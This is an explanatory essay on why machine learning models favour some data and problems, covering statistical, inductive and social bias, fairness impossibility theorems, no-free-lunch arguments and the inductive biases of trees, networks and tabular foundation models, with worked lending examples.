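# Why Machine Learning Models Favour Some Data and Problems, and Whether Explainability Standards Reduce the Resulting Bias

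## What do "bias" and "explainability" mean here?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which an algorithm fits a rule to past examples, instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. The rule is called a model, and the examples are its training data. Banks use models to choose borrowers, employers to sort job applications, and courts to help decide whether to grant bail. Some models treat one group worse than another. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) lists lending models that discriminate against Latino and African-American borrowers, medical models that discriminate against Black patients, and educational models that perform worse for minority students.

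A popular response to bias in machine learning is to demand explanations. *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports that 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also address fairness. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, lists uncovering bias among their benefits. Whether explanations help depends a good deal on which kind of bias and which kind of explanation is meant, since both words cover several things.

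### Three senses of "bias"

Suppose a bank has records showing the income of 5,000 past borrowers and whether each one repaid. To estimate a new applicant's chance of repaying, it chooses a method that fits a straight line, so every extra thousand in income raises the estimated chance by the same amount.

Choosing a straight line is an *inductive bias*, an assumption that makes a learning method prefer one pattern over others that fit the training data equally well. Countless wavy curves would fit the records as closely as the line but give different answers for incomes not in the records, so the data alone cannot determine which to use. Dietterich and Kong, in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*, trace this use of the word to Tom Mitchell in 1980 and explain why every method needs such a bias: a learner with no preferences has to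 consider every possible rule, and all those rules together predict every outcome equally. An absolute bias excludes some rules altogether, as the bank's method excludes curves, while a relative bias only ranks them. Methods that build decision trees, which are branching sets of yes-or-no questions, have a relative bias towards small trees.

Now suppose the real chance of repayment climbs steeply at low incomes and then levels off. A line cannot bend, so it comes out too high for the poorest and richest applicants and too low for those in the middle. With records of 5,000 different borrowers the bank would get a slightly different line and much the same misses. *Statistical bias* is this persistent part of the error. To find it at a given income, average the predictions over many training sets of the same size and subtract the true value:

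statistical bias = average prediction − true value

The variance is the scatter of the separate lines around their average. Leaving aside random noise in the outcomes, the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. A strong inductive bias tends to keep variance low, but an unsuitable one raises statistical bias. Dietterich and Kong measured this with a decision-tree program that can only divide the data along lines parallel to the axes. The program averaged 2,834 errors, 1,788 of them persistent, on an artificial problem with slanting boundaries. It averaged 17 errors, none persistent, on a problem with boundaries parallel to the axes.

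A model has *social bias* when it systematically treats groups of people differently in a way that someone judges unfair or harmful. Suppose most of group A have high incomes and most of group B have middling ones. The bank's line then overrates A and underrates B, so the bank turns away reliable borrowers from B more often. Here statistical bias led to social bias, but either can occur without the other. If both groups had the same spread of incomes, the line's errors would affect them equally. And a flexible curve with no persistent error could still do harm, for instance if members of B default more often because lenders have always charged them higher interest.

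Emory and Grossman (2026) write in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. That seems too strong, since the predictions in the interest-rate case are right on average. Their example of a weighted die is more helpful, because it shows that the same tendency can be fair or unfair depending on how it is used. A gambler who secretly uses a die that favours sixes cheats the other players, but a class that builds the same die after its teacher has promised better grades for sixes by any means cheats nobody.

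Official definitions of bias also differ. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of bias as the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth. Emory and Grossman cite another ISO definition, which describes bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups. A lender's model could be unbiased under one definition and biased under the other.

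### Bias as a broken symmetry

These senses may share a feature that the philosopher Thomas Kelly describes in *Bias*. He proposes that a bias is a systematic departure from a norm or standard, typically one of symmetry, which means treating like cases alike. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, apply this idea to AI and sort biases by the symmetry they break. An *error bias* is a mismatch between the model and the thing it represents. An *inequality bias* is a difference in the treatment of people or data points from different groups. A *process bias* is a gap between how the system reaches its answers and some ideal procedure, such as the rules of probability.

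The bank's persistent misses are an error bias, and its extra refusals of good borrowers in B are an inequality bias. The preference for straight lines is an inductive bias, which Waters and Honenberger classify as both an inequality bias and a process bias, because the method treats rival rules unequally before it has any evidence to choose between them. Their categories therefore do not match the three senses above one to one. The scheme is useful because it requires anyone who alleges bias to say which symmetry is broken and why it matters in that case. For example, a hospital that gives more care to higher-risk patients treats groups unequally, but most people would want it to.

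Philosophers have objected to the account as an explanation of what the word "bias" means. A reviewer of *Bias* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* imagines a referee who misapplies the same rule in every match, against both teams equally often. The referee departs systematically from the rules, yet seems incompetent rather than biased. This objection applies most strongly to the category of error bias, which counts any patterned mistake as bias. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that "bias" has a neutral sense. If Berker is right, saying that every model is biased will always sound like an accusation or an excuse, so it is safer to always qualify "bias" with an adjective.

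### Measuring differences between groups

Measuring the size of a disparity requires counting. Suppose the bank runs a trial in which it lends to everybody, so that it also learns how the people its model would have declined behave, which it never finds out in ordinary business. The figures are invented, with 100 applicants in each group.

| Group | Would repay, approved | Would repay, declined | Would default, approved | Would default, declined |
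|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| B | 24 | 16 | 6 | 54 |

A "positive" here is an approval, so a false positive is an approved applicant who defaults, and a false negative is a declined applicant who would have repaid.

| Measure | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share selected | approved ÷ all applicants | 60% | 30% |
| False positive rate | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 30% | 10% |
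| False negative rate | declined repayers ÷ all repayers | 20% | 40% |
| False discovery rate | approved defaulters ÷ all approved | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all applicants | 76% | 78% |

The model is two percentage points more accurate for group B than for group A, and approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups. But applicants who would repay are twice as likely to be refused a loan if they are in B, and B's approval rate is half of A's. In hiring, as Schwartz and colleagues note, US federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

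Could the bank equalise everything? Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why it cannot. Write p for the share of a group that would repay, its base rate. Of every 100 members, 100p would repay, and the model approves a fraction (1 − false negative rate) of them. The false discovery rate then fixes how many defaulters come in alongside each good borrower. Dividing those defaulters by all the defaulters in the group, 100(1 − p), gives

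FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

where FPR, FDR and FNR are the false positive, false discovery and false negative rates. The first factor is 1.5 for A and 0.67 for B, and the bank has no control over it. If the groups have the same false discovery rate and the same false negative rate, A's false positive rate must be 2.25 times B's. The only ways out are equal base rates, a model that never approves a defaulter, or one that never approves a reliable borrower.

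Chouldechova's own case was COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, the score marked Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, its maker, replied that a high-risk mark was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right. Recorded reoffending was 51% among the Black defendants and 39% among the white ones, so equal reliability forced the error rates apart. (A positive there means "high risk", so it is the false positive that hurts the person.)

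Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores. They required calibration, meaning that a score of 70% corresponds to a 70% chance in each group, and that people with the same eventual outcome get the same average score whichever group they belong to. Both conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, whether a machine or a human sets the scores. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that when base rates differ, any two of calibration, equal error rates and selecting the same share of each group are incompatible.

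A model can improve on one measure without getting worse on another, though people often take these theorems to rule that out. Suppose the bank adds rent payments to its data, and the model now approves 32 reliable borrowers from B instead of 24, and 8 defaulters instead of 6. The false negative rates are now equal at 20%, the false discovery rates are still equal, and the gaps in selection and in false positives have both narrowed. The accuracy gap has widened to eight points, but only because the model makes fewer mistakes about B. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) cites work in which extra data improved both fairness and accuracy.

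The theorems also concern exact or nearly exact equality. Bell and colleagues allowed small gaps between groups and found, by analysis and on five real datasets, many models that nearly equalised false positive, false negative and false discovery rates at once, even when base rates differed moderately. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, but it concerns gaps that shrink towards zero, so it doesn't rule out such models when gaps of several percentage points are tolerated.

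Any choice that remains is a moral one. The bank could use a rule with both error rates at 25% in each group. The rule would be 75% accurate for each group and would approve 55% of A and 45% of B, which passes the four-fifths test. But 33% of the approved borrowers in B would default, compared with 18% in A. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues for equal false positive rates in detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, and for calibration in a clinical score that a doctor reads. Anyone who claims that a bias has shrunk therefore has to say which measure they used.

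### What counts as an explanation

An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to see how its inputs produce its output. The bank might use a scorecard that gives three points for an income above some level and two for a year without missed payments, and approves applicants who score at least four. Anyone can check the decision by adding up the points. A *post hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied after training, usually because the model is too complicated to understand directly. The method might score how much each input contributed to the prediction (a *feature attribution*). The bank could then tell a refused applicant that income counted most against them.

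The scorecard is its own explanation, whereas a post hoc explanation is a separate approximation of a model and can be wrong. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) adds that post hoc methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs cannot reliably certify that the model is fair. A readable model can also be unfair. For example, a scorecard that deducts points for certain postcodes is easy to read, but it may disadvantage an ethnic group that lives there.

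Laws, technical standards and guidelines can all call for explanations, but they are not equally binding. A law is binding and enforceable. A technical standard is a document in which a body such as ISO sets out agreed definitions or procedures, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A guideline is advice. The NIST publication has "standard" in its title, but it describes its guidance as voluntary and without the force of law.

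### Three links between an explanation and less bias

An explanation can reduce a social bias only if it is accurate about the model, someone uses it to notice the bias, and someone able to change the outcome acts.

An explanation is inaccurate if the bank's tool blames income when the model relied on postcode. But people can fail to notice bias even when every explanation is accurate. Each of the 16 reliable borrowers whom the model declined in group B could receive a correct account of their own refusal, and none of them would learn that the false negative rate is 40% in their group and 20% in the other. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that human oversight, in which people monitor a system and step in, requires aggregate data from many decisions to check fairness between groups.

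Whether anyone acts on an explanation is a separate matter. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs sufficient knowledge of the situation, real power over the system or its effects, self-control, and the right intentions. Explanations can help with the knowledge, but they don't give a loan officer the authority to refit the model or make a manager who has that authority want to use it. Gaube and colleagues also warn that overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own, so people who do step in may make matters worse.

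Counting revealed the bank's disparity without any explanation of the model. An explanation might show why the gap exists and give a better idea of what to change. A fair test of its usefulness would compare people who have both the explanation and the counts with people who have only the counts.

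## Why must every learning method favour some problems over others?

Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner with no preferences cannot predict anything new. A small example is enough to check his argument.

Suppose the bank asks whether an applicant has a steady job, owns a home, and has missed a payment in the past year. The three yes-or-no answers combine in eight ways, so there are eight kinds of applicant. For simplicity, we assume that applicants of the same kind behave alike. The bank has records for five of the eight kinds.

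| Steady job | Owns home | Missed payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | repaid |
| yes | yes | yes | repaid |
| no | yes | yes | defaulted |
| no | no | no | defaulted |
| no | no | yes | defaulted |

It has never lent to X (job, no home, no missed payment), Y (job, no home, missed payment) or Z (no job, home, no missed payment).

There are 2⁸ = 256 rules that label every kind as repaying or defaulting. Only 2³ = 8 of them fit the five records, one for each way of labelling X, Y and Z. A learner with no preferences keeps all eight and predicts by majority vote. Four label X as repaying and four as defaulting, so the vote ties, as it does for Y and Z. A record of one of these kinds wouldn't help predict the other two. If X repays, for example, four rules remain, and they split evenly on both Y and Z.

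Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that with n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit the data. For any unseen input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these rules assign each label.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A learner can break the ties by preferring some rules to others. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that every learning method, however it breaks them, has the same expected error when averaged over all problems. He gave equal weight to every possible target function, meaning the true rule connecting inputs to labels, and scored predictions only on inputs outside the training data. Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that including the training inputs could make the results misleading, because a method could earn credit for memorising its records.

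Here are three rules that fit the bank's five records perfectly. The job rule approves anyone with a steady job. The job-and-home rule approves only applicants who have both. The reverse rule predicts the opposite of the job rule for everyone outside the records, which looks unreasonable. The table shows how many of each rule's three predictions are correct in each of the eight possible worlds.

| True outcomes for X, Y, Z | Job rule | Job-and-home rule | Reverse rule |
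|---|---|---|---|
| repay, repay, repay | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| repay, repay, default | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| repay, default, repay | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| repay, default, default | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| default, repay, repay | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| default, repay, default | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| default, default, repay | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| default, default, default | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Every rule averages 50% accuracy. A more sophisticated learner would do no better, because it must also make a prediction for each applicant, and any prediction about X is right in four of the eight worlds.

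Ebtekar and colleagues show that testing on held-back data does not remove the need to favour some problems over others. Suppose a statistician picks rules at random from those that fit the training data, discarding each one that fails the test, until one passes. That rule fits both the training data and the test data, but it is still no better than chance on everything else.

### What the equal weighting assumes

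Counting all target functions equally amounts to deciding by a fair coin toss whether each kind of applicant repays. The five records would then contain no information about X, Y or Z, so nobody could learn about them from the records. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, calls the equal weighting question-begging because it assumes that the world is unlearnable. Lenders and others who have used machine learning successfully don't face a world like that.

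Even without the averaging, every learning method has some possible source of data on which it will very probably do badly. In the table, each rule gets all three applicants wrong in some world. The claim that all methods are equally good depends on the coin tosses, but the weaker claim that every method suits some problems and fails on others does not.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) that most standard algorithms need two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules, which they call a model, and that an algorithm can be justified relative to that set. If the set is limited enough and the sample large enough, a method that picks the candidate with the fewest training errors will very probably choose one nearly as accurate as the best in the set. This assumes that old and new cases come independently from the same source. A bank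 that fits straight lines therefore has good reason to think it will find nearly the best line. Learning theory can't establish whether any straight line is good enough, because that depends on the borrowers.

Making the set of candidates small does not help either, because many sets are equally small. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, using arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 19. The function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Two formulas that fit these observations equally well are f(x) = x, which most people would guess, and f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). For an input of 0, the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. The first formula belongs to the family a₁x + a₀ and the second to the family x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, each of which has 19² = 361 members. Learning theory offers both families the same protection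 against overfitting (fitting the sample much better than new cases). The second family looks rigged, but the three observations provide no grounds for rejecting it.

### Can a preference for simplicity do the job?

The obvious reason to prefer f(x) = x is its simplicity. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues turn this into a general explanation in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given piece of data. Nearly all possible data are complex by this measure, because there are few short programs. Fewer than one string of bits in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. A target function drawn at random, as under the equal weighting, is therefore almost always patternless. But they argue that patternless data are extremely uncommon in practice. Real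 problems share much of their structure, and neural networks (models built from many layers of simple adjustable units) tend to learn rules with the same kind of structure. That would explain how a single family of models can succeed in many unrelated fields.

This is a plausible account of why machine learning works as often as it does. Its weak point is the word "simple", because the length of a description depends on the language. If the bank's form has separate boxes for "job" and "home", the job rule is shorter than the job-and-home rule. If it instead has one box for "employed homeowner" and another for "employed tenant", the job-and-home rule needs one box and the job rule needs two. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any preference can be made to count as simplicity in this way, since one can always devise a code that gives the favoured rules the shortest descriptions.

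Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity can partly answer this objection by pointing out that a program in one language can run in another if a translator is added, so switching languages changes every length by at most the length of the translator. That change may be negligible for enormous datasets, but for small ones it can outweigh all other differences in length, and a sufficiently odd language can rank short strings in any order.

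Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience cannot tell us which language to use, even though rules that are simple in our ordinary sense have worked before. They apply the counting argument one level up, treating each whole problem as a single case whose "label" is its target function. However many problems someone has solved, the equally weighted possibilities for the next one still include every target function in equal numbers. The same argument applies to evolution. In their toy example, creatures with every possible response face three tests, and only those that respond correctly survive. If all responses were equally common at the start, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth test.

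### The dispute in 2026

Ebtekar and colleagues nonetheless think they can defend a version of the simplicity preference. They start from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It runs every possible prediction program at once and averages their predictions, giving a program b bits long a weight of 2⁻ᵇ. The average therefore assigns any outcome at least 2⁻ᵇ times the probability that the program assigns to it. If loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so that a fair-coin guess loses one bit, the average loses at most b bits more than that program in total, however long the data run.

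They let the programs consult everything the predictor already has, including its stored data, its software and the contents of the internet. They call these resources an information vantage point. A program now counts as short if it takes little extra code to produce from these resources, so a state-of-the-art predictor that anyone can download is short, but one with next year's sports results written into it is not. They prove that a rival can beat this ideal by at most a fixed constant plus the amount of extra information about the data already in the rival's code.

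That partly answers the question "simple in which language?" The answer is whichever languages are available. But the guarantee is only comparative. In a world of coin tosses, the ideal predictor fails along with every other predictor, and Ebtekar and colleagues accept that they cannot be sure it will predict accurately. No computer can run it, and they say the evidence that modern AI systems approximate it is preliminary.

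Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, are more sceptical. They examine why large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. An experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2017 makes the textbook explanation, that training can reach only a limited set of rules, hard to believe. They replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones, and the networks learned the random labels almost perfectly but failed on new images. The same networks did well on new images when trained on the real labels. A set of rules large enough to fit random labels is far too large for the usual guarantee of good performance on new data.

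Many researchers now say that training selects the simplest of the rules that fit perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation relies on the simplicity of individual rules, and they know of no theorem linking that to success on new data. The classical theorems require only that the set of candidate rules be limited, and they hold even if every rule in the set is complicated, as in the family of cubic formulas above. Networks that compress well do have guarantees, but these are tight only if the rules that fit the data are compressible in the chosen code, which is again an assumption about the problem.

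The assumption may hold so often partly because people produce data in ways that make them look simple. CIFAR-10, a standard collection for testing image recognition, has 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. People chose the classes and gathered the pictures. The network receives only the colours of the pixels, so nobody wrote the visual patterns in by hand, but sorting and collecting the pictures may still leave patterns that are easy to find. This explanation works less well for text from the internet, which people wrote for their own purposes and which developers mostly use as they find it. Another possible explanation is that the world itself is simple, but that is a large metaphysical claim, and the success of machine learning can't be evidence for it if that success is also what the claim is meant to explain.

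Alternatively, there may be no general preference to defend, only local ones that suit particular kinds of data. Batterman and Woodward, cited by Sterkenburg and colleagues, argue that photographs of the real world have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Other researchers find that a bias nearly ideal for images suits tabular data poorly. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard the debate as far from settled. In the meantime, the local view seems the safest to act on, since it means looking for evidence that a bias suits the data at hand instead of trusting the bias because it is called simple.

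### Is an inductive bias a value judgement?

If data alone can't determine a learning method's bias, people must choose it, and some philosophers conclude that they do so according to their values. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson sets aside prejudiced data and commercial pressure on engineers, and argues that even a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests could not build a value-free algorithm. Any inference beyond the data needs assumptions, which Johnson calls canons of inference. The traditional defence of value-free science is that scientists should use only canons that serve truth, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity.

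Johnson replies that these can't be separated from social values. In one example, regulators approved a sleeping drug after trials that ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism, so women took doses that were too high. Treating the male body as standard made the science simpler, but that choice reflected whose bodies people regarded as standard. Ravit Dotan reaches a similar conclusion from the no-free-lunch theorems, arguing that if people can't choose between rules on accuracy, they have to use other considerations, and that social values are natural candidates.

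Sterkenburg thinks both arguments are too hasty. Engineers can choose a bias for the sake of accuracy, because they believe it fits the problem. The example is a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from US mail. They based its design on beliefs about shapes, namely that a stroke detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in another, and that shifting a digit slightly doesn't change which digit it is. A sceptic may say that nothing ultimately justifies these beliefs, but moral or political values can't justify them either.

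Sterkenburg doesn't claim that the digit reader was value-free. Its builders measured error in a way that suited their training algorithm, and someone had to decide that post from Buffalo, New York, was representative enough to learn from. Sterkenburg also concedes that choosing a learning algorithm is hard to separate from deciding what it is for. Johnson similarly notes that people would tolerate more mistakes from a program that detects humans to switch on an office light than from one that detects them to stop a car.

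The two agree that values enter every real system, but disagree about whether reasons of accuracy remain distinct from values. Whether a choice is value-laden or technical does not settle whether it is harmful. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, describe a lender that refuses some applicants whom its model would approve, because the model's confidence falls below a threshold that someone chose. Groups with fewer records tend to get less certain predictions, so a high threshold can disadvantage them even if nobody intended it.

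Sterkenburg's distinction seems worth keeping, because it takes different evidence to show that each kind of reason is mistaken. If the bank fits a straight line because it believes the chance of repayment rises steadily with income, its own records can prove it wrong. If it does so because a line needs little computation, or because it considers bad loans worse than turning away reliable borrowers, repayment records alone can't show whether that was the right choice.

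## Which kinds of data does each kind of model favour?

The bank knew that its model assumed a straight-line relationship, so it could check that assumption against repayment records. Other kinds of model also make assumptions, but most are harder to spot. One way to find them is to construct data on which a given kind of model fails.

### Linear models and decision trees

A linear model multiplies the value in each column by a weight and adds the results. It therefore assumes additive effects, meaning that a given value in one column contributes the same amount whatever the other columns contain. It can do well with few records because it has only one weight per column to estimate. It fails where the effect of one column depends on the value in another.

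Suppose a bank offers monthly or seasonal instalments, and its applicants are either salaried workers or fruit growers who earn most of their money in autumn. Borrowers repay if the schedule fits their income and default if it doesn't. Let x = 1 for growers and y = 1 for seasonal instalments, and suppose the bank uses a linear model that approves a loan when ax + by + c is above zero. The two good combinations, (0, 0) and (1, 1), require c > 0 and a + b + c > 0, so a + b + 2c must be positive. The two bad ones require a + c < 0 and b + c < 0, so the same sum must be negative, and no weights can satisfy both conditions. If an analyst notices the pattern and adds a column for "schedule fits income", a linear model can separate the good loans from the bad.

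A decision tree can represent this rule without the extra column by splitting on income and then on the schedule, but the usual training algorithms may not find the rule. They add one split at a time, picking whichever best separates repayers from defaulters at that point. If the four combinations are equally common, splitting on either income or the schedule alone leaves each group half repayers and half defaulters, so neither split scores as an improvement.

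Each question in an ordinary tree tests a single column. Trees therefore suit problems with thresholds, such as a benefit that starts at 65, but handle slanting boundaries badly, as Dietterich and Kong's error counts showed. A tree also gives the same prediction to everyone on the same final branch, so its prediction stays flat above the highest income in the records, even if the chance of repayment is still rising there. Practitioners have long preferred to combine many trees. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. The combined prediction changes in finer steps than a single tree's, but each question still tests only one column.

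### Convolutional networks

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and each unit in the first layer of an ordinary neural network has a separate weight for each one. A convolutional network slides a small filter, perhaps three pixels by three, over the image and uses the same nine weights at every position. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, and LeCun's digit reader relied on both assumptions.

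Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way breaks the first assumption, that neighbouring pixels are related. No information is lost, and an ordinary network learns as well as before because it never used the pixels' positions. A convolutional network loses its advantage because its filters now cover unrelated pixels. A table of loan applicants resembles the shuffled image, since its columns are ordered for convenience and neighbouring ones, such as postcode and age, need not be related. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) points out that designers have fitted deep networks to the spatial structure of their data, and that comparable structure is hard to find in tables, whose columns measure different kinds of things.

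### Why neural networks learn smooth patterns first

Neural networks also have a preference that comes from how they learn. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of each adjustment.

Take two applicants with almost the same income. A network responds similarly to similar inputs, so a change that raises its prediction for one applicant raises the other's nearly as much. Suppose that each unit of error on one applicant pushes that applicant's prediction by 0.505η and the neighbour's by 0.495η. The errors e₁ and e₂ then change at each step as follows:

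new e₁ = e₁ − η(0.505e₁ + 0.495e₂)

new e₂ = e₂ − η(0.495e₁ + 0.505e₂)

Adding the two lines shows that the sum of the errors is multiplied by 1 − η × 1. Subtracting them shows that the difference is multiplied by 1 − η × 0.01, so it shrinks much more slowly. This happens because the pushes reinforce each other when the two errors agree and almost cancel when they disagree.

The same thing happens with any number of examples if we linearise the training, which means treating the predictions as a linear function of the weights. With squared error as the measure, the errors split into components that shrink independently:

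error in component i after t steps = (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ × its starting error

Here λᵢ is large for smooth components, which similar examples share, and small for jagged ones, which differ sharply between similar examples. With η = 0.5, these fractions of the starting error remain:

| λ | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.006 | almost 0 |
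| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.007 |

Suppose the first applicant repaid, the second defaulted, and both predictions start at zero. After ten steps, the network predicts a 52% chance of repayment for the first and 48% for the second. It has learned their average almost exactly but hardly anything about the difference between them. Reducing the error in the predicted difference to 0.001 of its starting size would take about 1,380 steps.

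This slowness helps if the difference between the applicants was luck, because an engineer can stop training before the network fits that difference. It does harm if there is a real threshold between them, or if the irregular pattern holds for a small group. The formula is exact only under linearisation, which is a good approximation for very wide networks whose weights barely move. In other networks the λs change during training. However, Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Rahaman and colleagues that found that neural networks have the same preference for slowly varying functions.

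### Trees against networks on tables

This preference has hurt the performance of networks most on tabular data, where each column holds a different kind of measurement. Grinsztajn and colleagues compared three tree methods with four kinds of network on 45 datasets, using at most 10,000 training rows in the main tests. They tried about 400 settings per dataset for each method, and the trees performed better no matter how many settings they allowed. They then altered the data to find out why.

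The first experiment smoothed the labels in the training data, so that similar rows had similar outcomes. Light smoothing markedly reduced the trees' accuracy but barely affected the networks'. The irregularities it removed must therefore have been real patterns, which the trees had learned and the networks apparently had not.

Next, the researchers varied the number of uninformative columns. Removing up to half the columns, starting with the least important, reduced the accuracy of boosted trees only slightly. It also narrowed the gap between trees and simple networks, while adding columns of random noise widened it. A tree can ignore a useless column by never splitting on it, whereas a simple network starts with weights on every column and has to learn to reduce the influence of the useless ones.

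The last change was a rotation, which replaces every column with a weighted mixture of all the columns. Rotating age and income by 45 degrees gives one column proportional to age plus income and another proportional to income minus age. The distances between applicants stay the same, and the rotation hardly affects a simple network, because its first layer takes weighted mixtures anyway. A tree that needed one cut at a certain income now needs many cuts to approximate the same boundary. The trees had been ahead, but after random rotations the networks beat them. *Back To The Roots* (2023) describes a similar asymmetry in a physics problem. With rotated data and three added noise columns, boosted trees did no better than chance, while a network still beat chance.

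The rotation result also helps explain why useless columns cause trouble. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a theorem by Andrew Ng that a learner unaffected by rotating the data needs, in the worst case, a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Such a learner makes no use of the fact that someone chose "age" and "income" as separate, meaningful columns.

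These experiments are stronger evidence than a ranking of models, because each one changes a property of the data and shows which models perform worse as a result. But they cover a fairly narrow range of data. The benchmark left out time series, missing values, and any dataset on which a linear model came within 5% of both a network and boosted trees. The bank therefore can't use it to estimate how often a linear model would have been good enough.

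### Changing the preference

If a network's preference for smoothness is part of the problem, changing that preference should help. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed it through the activation function, the rule each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs before passing on the result. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Earlier work had suggested that ReLU is a major source of networks' preference for simple functions.

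The researchers let the activation function take almost any shape by joining about 50 adjustable points with straight lines. An inner loop trained a new network with the function held fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the function to reduce the error on held-out data, and the process repeated with new starting weights. To measure a trained network's complexity, they moved in a straight line from one training example to another and added up all the rises and falls in the network's output.

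On four standard image collections, the learned functions improved accuracy very little. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smooth variant that engineers already use widely. ReLU seems well suited to classifying images, perhaps because researchers spent years choosing designs by how well they did on such tasks. When the task was instead to predict the class number of the same images as a quantity, the learned functions clearly improved performance.

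Learned activation functions closed the gap between simple networks and boosted trees on 16 of Grinsztajn and colleagues' tabular datasets. Learning a separate function for each input column worked best and sometimes beat the trees. The resulting networks had sharp boundaries parallel to the axes, as trees do, although they weren't designed to. Teney and colleagues also tried 22 arithmetic-like tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after a division. A single activation function learned across all 22 tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

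The search selected for accuracy on held-back data, not for complexity, so the rise in complexity is a finding and not a result of the search's design. The rise wasn't universal, as some tabular datasets favoured simple functions, and ReLU did quite well on those. On one image collection, networks with different activation functions reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity, so complexity alone doesn't fully describe a network's preferences. The experiments used small, plain networks, so they are better evidence that the preference can be changed than of what a state-of-the-art system would gain from changing it.

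### Models that learn their preferences from artificial tables

Advising the bank to use boosted trees would have been sound in 2022, but that advice is now out of date for many tables. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports that deep networks, whether trained from scratch or pretrained, can match or surpass boosted trees on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

Networks of the second sort, called tabular foundation models, get their preferences in an unusual way. Developers generate millions of artificial tables, hide some of the labels, and train a network to fill them in. The bank then supplies its past records together with the new applicants, and the network predicts the missing outcomes without any further training. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives the calculation that such a network approximates:

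p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

D stands for the bank's records, x for a new applicant and y for the outcome. Each θ is a process that could have produced the records. The prediction is an average over all these processes, weighted by how well each one fits the records and how often the developers' generator produces it.

The job rule and the job-and-home rule disagreed about the applicant with a steady job and no home. If the generator produces only these two rules, and the job rule three times as often, their weights start at 75% and 25%. Both rules fit the records equally well, so the weights don't change, and the model gives the applicant a 75% chance of repaying. The developers have broken the tie by deciding how often each rule occurs in the artificial data.

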